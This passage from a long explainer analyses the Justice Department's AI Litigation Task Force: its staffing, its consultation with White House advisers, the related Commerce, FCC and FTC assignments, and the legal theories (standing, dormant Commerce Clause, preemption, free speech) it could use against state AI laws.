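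The clause may matter more for other kinds of laws. If a state restricted the prices that companies set with AI, for instance, the Antitrust Division's lawyers would know more than the Civil Division's. Woodward supervises both divisions and could informally arrange for the antitrust lawyers to help.

### How many lawyers does it have?

The department has not published the number of people on the task force. In the January memo, Bondi did not specify a budget or an office, and she did not name a staff director or any of the four offices' representatives. She identified the chair and vice chair only by their titles, so outsiders know they are Blanche and Woodward because those two hold the jobs.

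Her use of "representatives" suggests that members keep their positions in their own offices and meet as needed. If so, the task force is closer to a committee than to a new division, and may not need a budget or premises. Its "sole responsibility" would then apply to the committee as a whole, while its members would still have other work. The people who draft complaints and appear in court might not be members.

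The department has fewer lawyers to draw on than before. Mass firings and resignations had "hollowed out" its workforce by August 2026, according to Richer, who gave no figures for the losses. In his first speech after his confirmation, Blanche promised the remaining staff that he would listen to their ideas and welcome disagreement.

The most specific staffing figure comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Written Questions for Stanley Edmund Woodward, Jr* (2025), in which Senator Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Civil Rights Division had lost about 70 percent of its personnel, including more than 250 lawyers. He was asking Woodward, then a nominee, how he would oversee the remaining staff. Durbin was a critic of the division's new direction, and his figure, from May 2025, predates the division's entry into the Colorado case by eleven months, so the number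 of lawyers may have changed by then. The figure also doesn't cover the Civil Division, which matters more to the task force.

Woodward's office has lost at least one experienced litigator, Richard Lawson, a deputy associate attorney general who had unsuccessfully defended Trump's executive orders against four major law firms. Three days before Bondi signed her memo, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Litigator for Trump’s Big Law Fights Decamps for MAGA Group* (2026) reported that he had left for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He had withdrawn from at least five cases the previous October.

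The department also needs its remaining lawyers for other projects. According to CBS News, Woodward addressed the Antitrust Division in October 2026 to persuade its lawyers to take temporary posts in the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which the department had created that April. His appeal suggests that the department has few lawyers to spare. In November, the department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which Dille described as the department's main link to a new White House group on AI.

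A staff shortage would limit some kinds of challenge more than others. A statement of interest is a single brief that a few lawyers can write in weeks. Intervention takes more work, but in Colorado xAI had already filed a complaint and its lawyers could share the work. A lawsuit the department starts alone takes much more, because its lawyers must gather the evidence, find witnesses to the harm, answer the state's motions and handle any appeal. The department could probably handle several of these at once if the affirmative litigation branch is well staffed, but it has not published the branch's headcount either.

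## How does it work with the White House and other federal agencies?

The task force must consult four White House advisers about which state laws to challenge, but the advisers have no veto. Trump gave related assignments to the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FTC, and called for a federal statute. None of that work appears to have produced a binding federal rule by December 2026, so the task force still has to base its arguments on older law.

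### The four advisers

When Bondi signed her memo in January 2026, David Sacks was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* described him as a prominent Silicon Valley venture capitalist. Michael Kratsios was the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Kevin Hassett was the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy and ran the National Economic Council. David Warrington was Counsel to the President, the chief lawyer in the White House. The duty to consult is tied to the posts, so it continues when new people fill them.

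Sacks had the largest role. In the Federal Register text, Trump told Commerce, the FCC and the FTC to consult Sacks too, and told Sacks and Kratsios to draft the federal statute together. Hassett and Warrington had a part only in the task force's work and in the Commerce evaluation. Sacks had also been open about which laws he disliked. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, he cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of unnecessary regulation.

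Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 but stayed on as a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has no authority over the Justice Department. By early October he had a successor of sorts in Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Curi (2026) called "the new AI czar" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group on AI policy.

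"Czar" is a nickname, and Clayton may not hold the formal title of Special Advisor. If nobody holds it, the task force would presumably consult Clayton instead.

The advice the task force receives may have changed more than the procedure for getting it. Curi counted Sacks among those who worry that new regulation would leave the leading AI companies with less competition. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, and the Commerce Department was already managing voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Clayton's job is to keep these groups working together. He might be less eager than Sacks to challenge a state law that requires safety reports, but neither he nor the Justice Department has said publicly whether the task force has consulted him.

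### What "consult from time to time" requires

The phrase requires only that the task force seek the advisers' views at some point. The task force can choose when, and it does not have to follow their advice, meet with them regularly or keep a record. Outside parties cannot enforce this duty or any other part of the order.

The consultation is about "the emergence of specific State AI laws that warrant challenge", which covers the choice of targets. It does not cover the legal theory, the timing of a complaint or the terms of a settlement, although the advisers are free to raise them.

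The word "emergence" suggests that Trump wanted the advisers to give early warning. If a legislature passed the imaginary law on testing AI bookkeeping software, the companies that sell the software would probably complain to the White House before anyone in the Civil Division had read the law, and an adviser could pass the complaint on.

The White House can also influence a state law without the task force. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Thad Claggett, a Republican state lawmaker in Ohio who was working on an AI bill, said he would ask the White House for input once the bill was ready. Legislators who do this may change their bills enough that nobody needs to sue over them. The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about the task force.

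### Should the White House help choose whom to sue?

Supporters of strong presidential control cite the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. On this view, Blanche works for Trump, and suing a state over its AI law is a policy choice for which voters can hold the president responsible. The Supreme Court strengthened that position in *Trump v. United States* (2024) by holding that a president cannot be prosecuted for his discussions with Justice Department officials. That case was about criminal investigations, but its reasoning about who controls the department is broader.

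The opposing view took hold after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. Attorneys general of both parties have since limited which White House officials may discuss particular cases with the department, and have usually routed those discussions through the White House counsel. They wanted decisions to sue to depend on the law and the evidence, not on who had influence with the president. Congress has also passed a law putting the attorney general in charge of the government's lawsuits. A president who dislikes the result can replace the attorney general, but on this view he should not have his advisers run the cases.

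White House involvement is easier to justify here than in a criminal investigation, because whether states should regulate AI is a question of national policy and a win for the task force would not send anyone to prison.

The main danger is favoritism. The department took xAI's side in both Colorado and Minnesota. One innocent explanation is that xAI had sued, and the department can only join existing lawsuits. Still, an adviser who passes on one company's complaints could turn a policy about state laws into a service for a well-connected firm. The older practice of going through the counsel's office gives some protection against that, but Trump gave the task force direct access to three policy advisers as well as the counsel.

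The president's power to dismiss officials may matter more than the formal rules. His removal of Bondi in April gave her successor good reason to take White House requests seriously, whatever "consult" formally requires.

### The related assignments

Trump gave most of the agencies 90 days, which ended on March 11, 2026.

| Assignment | Deadline | Produced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | A notice on September 3 that left the AI condition for later |
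| FCC: a proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies onerous state laws | Apparently nothing |
| FTC: a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | A proposed statement on July 1, apparently not yet final |
| White House advisers: a proposal for a federal statute | None | An outline for Congress in March |

### Broadband money

The broadband condition could hurt a state without any lawsuit. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a fund of about $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. About $21 billion remained after the first round of state proposals, which NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, credited to the Trump administration's decision to favor the cheapest technology over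 fiber, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

States hope to spend some of the remaining money on "non-deployment" uses, meaning things other than building networks. People at NTIA's listening sessions in the spring discussed digital literacy, access to devices and affordability. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wants the money to help pay for precision farming technology.

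Trump told NTIA to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for these non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He also told it to explain how differing state AI rules threaten the broadband program. The Commerce evaluation is supposed to determine which laws are onerous, so a lawsuit by the task force would not by itself cost a state any broadband money. Other agencies could still count a lawsuit against the state when they set conditions on their own grants.

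NTIA has repeatedly postponed the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported on March 6 that Roth was delaying the guidance, due March 11, to review the many comments and hear from state officials again. In June she told a House subcommittee that it would come "this summer".

On September 3 NTIA opened a new round of construction funding for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses to "subsequent guidance". Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* notes that this guidance will also have to specify which states lose access because of their AI laws. The next day the agency said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

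By the end of September, six senators led by Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had written to the Commerce Department urging it to release the guidance, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) noted that the department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines. NTIA does not appear to have named any excluded states since then.

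The delay holds up money for every state, including those without an AI law the administration would call onerous. Legislators also cannot tell what a new AI law would cost their states, and no state can easily challenge a condition that NTIA has not yet written.

Once NTIA writes it, an excluded state would have a good argument, because Congress set out the program's purposes in 2021 and did not make a state's AI laws a condition of the money. If a state sued, Justice Department lawyers outside the task force would have to defend NTIA.

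### The FCC's disclosure standard

The FCC regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. Trump told its chair, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Carr could comply fully and still decide against a standard.

Carr said a day after the signing that the commission would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). FedScoop reported that he later repeated the promise and added, "We're open-minded on where that goes." But his 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list of onerous laws. Commerce missed its deadline in March, which delayed the FCC's deadline too.

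The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in a separate inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. In one paragraph, the commission asked about state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general replied that the paragraph "reaches far beyond the FCC's authority" and gave too little notice of what the commission might preempt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy advocacy group, also argued that Congress had not given the FCC power over state AI laws.

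The same objection would apply to a disclosure standard. An AI model is software, and its developers are not obviously providing communications by wire or radio just because people use it over the internet.

Still, a valid standard could help the task force a great deal, because it would be a binding regulation. Suppose the FCC required developers to send a confidential safety summary to the federal government and barred states from demanding anything more. The task force could argue that this rule preempted the publishing and reporting duties in California's SB 53. California would argue that the rule was invalid, and if a judge agreed, the preemption argument would fail.

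The task force would also have to wait for the commission to adopt such a rule, which normally requires publishing a proposal, taking comments, responding to the important ones and voting. Opponents would almost certainly sue afterward.

### The FTC's statement on "truthful outputs"

The FTC enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump told the commission to explain when this ban preempts state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The instruction addresses his complaint in the order that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal treatment of protected groups.

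The FTC released a proposed statement on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register six days after its release, with comments due by July 31.

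Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported on the FTC's proposal on July 10. The article also covers the Justice Department's support for xAI and the creation of the task force. Stateline asked the FTC whether any state or city laws currently violated federal law and got no response.

The FTC argues that people who use an AI system generally expect it to aim for accuracy, or at least for what they asked of it. A company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. If a state law forces the company to do this, the company cannot obey both the state and the federal government. The state law is then "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", in the words of the FTC's announcement. The preemption would be implied because Congress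 did not write a clause into the act that overrides state laws of this kind.

The argument has a gap, because whether a practice is deceptive depends on what the customer has been told. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, observes that the FTC would not forbid steering outright and instead emphasizes disclosure to consumers. Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applicants tells its customers that it adjusts the scores to comply with Colorado law. The customers know what they are buying, and the company can obey both governments. The conflict would remain only if Colorado also required the company to keep the adjustment secret.

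EPIC (2026) made a related objection in its comments to the FTC, writing that complying with a consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the commission lacks authority to preempt state laws in any case.

Colorado had already replaced its law in May with a lighter statute, SB 26-189, that focuses on disclosure. The original was due to take effect on June 30, one day before the FTC released its proposal. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the proposal suggests that federal law may preempt even the replacement. That would be harder to argue, since it is difficult to see how telling people about an AI system deceives them.

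A final version of the FTC's statement would give the task force only modest help. BCLP notes that the FTC took the unusual step of asking for comments on it, but it would still not be a binding rule. The task force could cite it as the view of the agency that knows section 5 best, and a judge could find it persuasive. But only section 5 itself, which Congress passed long before AI models were sold, could preempt a state law here, so the task force could make the same argument without the statement.

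Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption", especially alongside the task force. He also thought a federal attempt to define a "neutral" or "accurate" answer would raise its own free-speech problems.

The proposal is meant to relieve AI companies of state rules, but it could also leave them with a vague federal one. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC would use section 5 against companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed aims. Tyler Thompson of the law firm Reed Smith told Stateline it was "huge news" that a company could face a deceptive-practices claim for tweaking its model. All developers adjust their models, and many adjustments involve judging what counts as a fair or balanced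 answer.

### The proposal for a federal statute

A federal statute would help the task force most because Congress can specify explicitly which state laws it is overriding. The department's lawyers would then no longer have to infer a conflict from an old law on deceptive advertising or defend an agency's power to regulate AI.

The White House released its outline on March 20, 2026. Besides preemption, it asked Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised it, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

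An outline leaves Congress to write the difficult parts, such as the definition of AI development. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft with a three-year preemption. Fortune (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft met "withering criticism" from key members of both parties that month. Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption statute since.

By October the White House seemed less interested in legislation. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that the worst thing the government could do was assume its knowledge was fixed and write rules with unintended consequences. He suggested that regulation might instead be divided among federal agencies. His objection was to federal rules for AI companies and would not apply to a law that only blocked state rules. But Democrats are unlikely to vote for a law that removes state protections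 without replacing them, so his reluctance makes a deal harder.

### Do these agencies work through the task force?

The order creates only one formal channel to the task force, a Commerce Department evaluation that is supposed to identify laws to refer to it. Trump did not tell the FCC or the FTC to send the task force anything, or tell the task force to consult either commission. Bondi did not mention any of the three agencies in the Justice Department memo. No public document shows that officials set up another channel later.

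The task force likely has informal links with both commissions. Sacks was supposed to advise all three while he was in his post, so he could have told each what the others were doing. The Justice Department branch that probably handles the task force's cases also brings lawsuits under the FTC Act, and its lawyers presumably talk to the FTC often.

The two agencies do not seem to have coordinated closely, however. The department joined the case against Colorado's law on April 24, more than two months before the FTC proposed its theory about the same law. If they had planned this together, the FTC would probably have issued its statement first so that the department's lawyers could cite it. Both agencies probably chose Colorado because Trump had singled out its law in the order.

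## On what legal grounds can it challenge a state law?

Under the January memo, the task force can argue that a state AI law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". Before a judge considers any of these grounds, the Justice Department has to show that the United States may bring the case. The United States needs an injury of its own, which gives it standing, and a legal basis for asking a court to block the law.

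### Can the United States sue a state over its AI law?

A plaintiff has standing if it has suffered, or will soon suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably fix. An AI company can show this easily, because complying with a state AI law costs it money. The United States does not have to comply with a state's rules for chatbots, so its injury is harder to identify.

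Two rulings from early 2026 show the difficulty. The department had sued Michigan and Hawaii in spring 2025 to stop them from suing fossil fuel companies over climate change. Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the Michigan case in January (Michigan Attorney General, *Federal Court Dismisses Lawsuit Seeking to Block Climate Action Against Fossil Fuel*, 2026). The department had argued that Michigan's claims would injure "federal sovereign interests", but Michigan had not yet filed any (ArentFox Schiff, *Michigan Federal Court Rejects Trump Administration Efforts to Quash Michigan State Action*).

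Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the other case in April (*Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, 2026). She wrote that the department's theory required four guesses: what Hawaii would claim, that it would win, how the companies would react, and that their reaction would hurt federal interests. If that were enough, she reasoned, the federal government could block any state lawsuit against a private company by alleging that the suit might interfere with the executive branch's goals.

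A suit over an AI law would be somewhat stronger than the Hawaii suit, in which Gillmor noted that the department was not challenging anything the state's legislature had passed. An enacted statute establishes what companies must do. But the department would still have to explain how the companies' costs injure the United States, and "slower AI development" sounds much like the energy-policy harm that Gillmor found too speculative.

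The department's better argument is that a state injures the United States whenever it violates federal law. In its Hawaii complaint, the department claimed "sovereign, proprietary, and parens patriae interests", the last meaning the government's interest in protecting its people. It later relied on *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), where the Supreme Court wrote that a violation of federal law injures the nation's sovereignty. Judge Gillmor treated *Stevens* as a case about money, since the Vermont agency had allegedly overbilled the federal government. A department official responded that she ignored precedent on "the United States' interest in the supremacy of federal law", according to Inside Climate News' *Judge Dismisses Trump Administration's Bid to Block Hawaii Climate Lawsuit*.

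*Arizona v. United States* (2012) gives his argument some support. The Supreme Court blocked parts of a state immigration law at the federal government's request without asking whether the law had cost the government money. But the government was defending immigration statutes that Congress had passed. The sovereignty argument is much weaker when a state has defied only a president's policy.

The department also needs a right to ask for an injunction, and no statute gives it a general right to sue states over their AI laws. Bamzai and Bray, in *Debs and the Federal Equity Jurisdiction*, argue that it does not need such a statute. Their leading example is *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a national railroad strike. They trace the power to seek injunctions to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which let the United States bring suits "in equity",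 the branch of law from which injunctions come.

Bamzai and Bray think this power has an old limit. In their view, when no statute authorizes the suit, the government should have to connect its claim to a property interest, either its own or one the public shares, such as keeping a highway clear. A state's disclosure rule for AI models would rarely affect federal property, so a judge who adopted their view could dismiss many of the task force's possible cases.

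Courts have not settled whether the federal government has a broad power to sue states over their laws. In the immigration cases, both sides assumed that the government could sue. The Supreme Court agreed in 2021 to decide whether the Biden administration could sue Texas over its abortion law, then dismissed the case without answering. Administrations of both parties have wanted this broad power. In 2020 William Barr, then Trump's attorney general, suggested that he might sue states over strict COVID-19 limits.

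The department can avoid most of these problems by supporting a company that has already sued. It doesn't need standing to submit a statement of interest, because filing one does not make it a party. If it intervenes and asks for the same relief as the company, the company's standing is generally enough. Andy Jung wrote in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation that the department faces greater challenges in cases it brings on its own.

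### Does a state AI law unduly burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred that this power limits state laws even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Sacks had suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws through its commerce power, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". The two positions are compatible, since Congress could override these laws but has not, and until it does, states may regulate interstate trade within the limits of the dormant Commerce Clause.

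Courts apply two tests:

- **Discrimination.** A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Judges almost always strike down a law that does, unless the state had no other way to serve a legitimate purpose.
- **Undue burden.** A law that treats everyone alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". This wording comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona for requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state.

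Challengers could once also argue that a state may not in practice control business conducted elsewhere. The Supreme Court largely ended that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold there came from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate but said that its effects outside California made it invalid. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The court left some room to challenge a law that directly regulates sales with no connection to the state.

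The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Three of the five thought judges could not weigh a cost to farmers against a moral benefit to Californians. Four of the five thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Bullock reads *Ross* to mean that a state law generally survives unless it discriminates on purpose. This reading goes slightly too far, because six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test for laws that do not discriminate.

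If a state required companies that offer large AI models to its residents to publish a summary of their safety tests before release, the result of a legal challenge would depend on how the legislature wrote the rule.

| Version of the rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Only developers based in other states must publish | Invalid, because it discriminates |
| Developers must run the tests at a laboratory inside the state | Probably invalid, for much the same reason as Arizona's cantaloupe rule |
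| No developer may release a model anywhere in the country before publishing | Vulnerable, because it covers sales with no connection to the state |
| Every developer that offers a model in the state must publish | Probably valid |

The last version is the closest to the real laws. Anyone in the country could read the summary, and a developer in Texas would have to write it, but after *Ross* such effects are not enough. The department would need evidence that the rule seriously disrupts trade, for example that developers had withdrawn their models from the state. The cost of a few weeks of staff time would be too small a burden. The state would argue that the summaries help its residents and regulators spot dangerous products.

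Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some of these safety laws fail the *Pike* test. The firm contended that proposals such as New York's law on frontier models were unlikely to make anyone much safer, so even a moderate burden would outweigh their benefits. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traced the commerce language in Trump's order to that argument. Bullock replied that the firm was making a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature had made the opposite one. He added that the Supreme Court in *Pike* had distinguished Arizona's rule, which was meant to protect the reputation of local growers, from safety laws.

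Some conservatives also doubt the theory. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in The Daily Signal, notes that this doctrine centers on discrimination, while state AI laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds a technological reason for doubt. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on online material partly because websites could not tell where their readers were and so had to follow New York's rules everywhere. Companies can now locate their users and change a product state by state. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and acknowledged how much the internet had changed.

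This reply works better for some AI laws than for others. A company can add a warning to its chatbot in Washington alone, but a rule about training would affect its customers everywhere. *Paxton* was also a free speech case. Still, the pork producers lost even though they argued that they could not easily separate the meat bound for California from the rest.

In Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the legal scholar Bernard Bell argues that courts should refuse to hear these claims from the department when the state law does not discriminate, even though they hear the same claims from companies. He would rely on the political question doctrine, under which courts decline issues that the Constitution leaves to another branch. The Constitution gives Congress the power to decide when state rules burden trade too much. Normally,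 a president who wants such a decision has to persuade Congress to act. If the president can get it from a judge instead, Congress has to pass a law to reverse it.

Bell concedes that that doctrine normally stops every plaintiff from raising an issue, so it is an awkward way to stop only one plaintiff. He also accepts that the president may have more freedom where a state interferes with foreign trade. A judge would probably find it easier to dismiss the department's case for lack of standing.

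The department has made commerce claims in other cases. Its climate suits against Hawaii and Michigan used *Pike*'s "clearly excessive" wording, according to the law firm Fredrikson, but both judges dismissed the suits without deciding that point. Jenner & Block noticed that the department's complaint against Colorado's AI law did not mention effects on other states. The omission is surprising because interstate commerce is the first ground in the order, but it does not prove that the department thinks the theory is weak, since xAI had already raised a commerce claim in that case.

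### Which federal laws could preempt a state AI law?

Preemption takes three forms:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress barred states from regulating fares, routes and services.
- **Field preemption.** Federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with it. In the *Arizona* case, the Supreme Court found that Congress had done this with the registration of immigrants.
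- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both the state and the federal rule, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. An executive order can have similar force when a president uses power that Congress has delegated. But Congress has not given the president power to displace state AI laws, so Trump's order cannot preempt them by itself.

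Express preemption is of limited use to the task force, because Congress has not passed a general statute on AI. Some older statutes would preempt small parts of state AI laws. If a state banned companies from setting prices with AI, for example, the Airline Deregulation Act would probably exempt airlines. A federal statute on medical devices could likewise block some state rules for AI that diagnoses patients, but neither statute would help a chatbot company.

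Field preemption is even less promising, since federal agencies regulate very little of AI development. Jung thinks a Senate bill on voluntary best practices for AI could eventually let agencies occupy the field. That seems optimistic, because states could still set mandatory standards alongside voluntary federal ones.

This leaves conflict preemption. The government's best argument is the FTC's theory that section 5 of the FTC Act overrides any state law that forces a company to secretly distort its model's answers. The department would have a good claim to standing because it would be defending an act of Congress.

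The difficulty is finding a state law that requires deception. Bullock points out that Colorado's original statute covered only "unlawful" differences in how AI treats people, so it could require a false answer only where another law already did. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used section 5 to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

Bell expects three further obstacles for any attempt to read preemption into a general statute:

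- Judges are supposed to presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, although he admits that they often ignore this presumption.
- Since 2024 they have owed less deference to an agency's reading of its own statute.
- Under the major questions doctrine, they hesitate to find the answer to a question of great economic or political importance in an old, general law.

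He thinks the third obstacle is larger because Congress had recently considered a moratorium on state AI laws and rejected it.

The FCC would have similar trouble if it issued a disclosure standard under the Communications Act. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock describes as a staunch supporter of preemption, studied the idea and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

Supporters of the task force can point to a recent preemption win in another field. New York had passed a law to make fossil fuel companies pay for damage from climate change. Trump singled it out in an April 2025 executive order, and the department sued New York and filed a statement of interest in other plaintiffs' cases against the law. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) reports that those plaintiffs, including West Virginia and 21 other states, won. The department's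 own suit was still pending.

The case shows that a court can use an older federal statute to defeat a new kind of state law. That statute, the Clean Air Act (the "CAA" of the title), gives a federal agency detailed control over air pollution. The task force has no equivalent to rely on, because no federal agency has comparable control over AI.

The department could also argue that state AI laws interfere with foreign affairs, given how much the administration has said about competition with China. It made such a claim in the climate suits. The most helpful precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law because it conflicted with the president's policy on insurance claims from the Holocaust. But the president had set out that policy in agreements with foreign governments. Trump's order is more like the presidential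 memorandum in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which the court held could not override state law, even to carry out the country's treaty obligations.

Practitioners have mostly been skeptical. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* concluded that the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for preempting state AI laws broadly. Jung largely agreed, although he supports federal oversight of AI. He wrote that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and that only Congress can preempt broadly.

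### What does "otherwise unlawful" add?

The phrase matters most for claims based on the constitutional rights of companies and individuals. In its complaint against Colorado, for example, xAI alleged that the state's law violated free speech and equal protection and was too vague to follow, in addition to making a commerce claim, according to Jenner & Block.

Free speech is probably the most useful of these arguments against AI laws in general. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* predicted the department would argue that a model's outputs are speech and that state rules about their content must survive strict scrutiny. A state must then show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. States would respond that they are regulating conduct, such as discrimination in hiring, and that any effect on speech is incidental. Manatt thought this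 argument was forceful but that the courts were far from settling the question.

Disclosure rules raise a slightly different problem, because they make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant when a state requires plain facts about a product, but stricter when it asks for opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The hypothetical rule on safety tests would be fairly secure if it asked for the tests and their results, but more vulnerable if it made developers explain whether their models promote "extremism".

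But these rights belong to the companies, and a plaintiff normally has to assert its own rights. Between 1977 and 1980, three federal appeals courts held that the government could not sue a state or city on its own authority for violating people's rights under the Fourteenth Amendment. Bamzai and Bray think the judges never fully explained the limit they were applying, but the decisions are a serious obstacle. They matter for free speech claims too, because the First Amendment restricts the states only through the Fourteenth. One of the three courts covers California, so the department, acting alone, would have trouble bringing a free speech case against SB 53.

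Congress has made an exception for equal protection. A 1964 civil rights provision, the U.S. Code's *Intervention by Attorney General* (2024), lets the attorney general join a case someone else started over unequal treatment because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. He must certify that the case is "of general public importance". The United States can then get the same relief as if it had brought the case itself.

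This helps explain why equal protection was an attractive claim against Colorado, where xAI had already sued. The provision would not have let the department start that case, and it does not mention free speech. For a free speech challenge, the department's safest course is to wait for a company to sue and then file a statement of interest.

The United States does have one constitutional claim of its own. A state may not regulate the federal government directly or treat it or its contractors worse than others. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022), striking down a state law that made it easier for workers at a federal nuclear site to claim compensation. If a state imposed special duties on companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, the department could sue and would have a good chance of winning. Most state AI laws do not single out federal contractors.

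## How is a state law supposed to be chosen?

In the order, Trump set out a process for choosing which state laws to challenge. The Commerce Department reviews the states' AI laws and identifies some to refer to the task force, four White House advisers give their views, and the attorney general decides. The Justice Department might not sue even when it has a plausible claim.

Commerce had until March 11, 2026 to publish its evaluation and does not appear to have done so by early December. The attorney general can act without the evaluation.

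### The route, step by step

Suppose a state enacted the imaginary law on yearly tests of AI bookkeeping software.

1. **Commerce reviews the law.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's staff would compare it with the "minimally burdensome" policy in the order. They might conclude that the yearly test costs too much and list the law for referral.
2. **The advisers comment.** They get two chances, because the text in the Federal Register requires Commerce to consult the same four officials while it writes the evaluation. The task force then consults them about which laws "warrant challenge".
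3. **The attorney general decides.** Blanche, or someone he designates, could sue, support a company's lawsuit or do nothing. Section 3 covers the laws that Commerce identifies only "if appropriate", so a referral is a recommendation.

Trump set a deadline only for the first step. The bookkeeping law could wait indefinitely for the other two, and nobody would have to tell the state that its law was under review.

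### What must Commerce put in the evaluation?

Under section 4 of the order, Commerce must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and also laws it thinks should be referred to the task force. Trump did not say whether these have to be the same laws. The two groups would probably overlap a great deal, but a law identified as onerous can cost a state some of its broadband money, while a referral can lead to a lawsuit.

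At a minimum, Commerce must identify two kinds of law:

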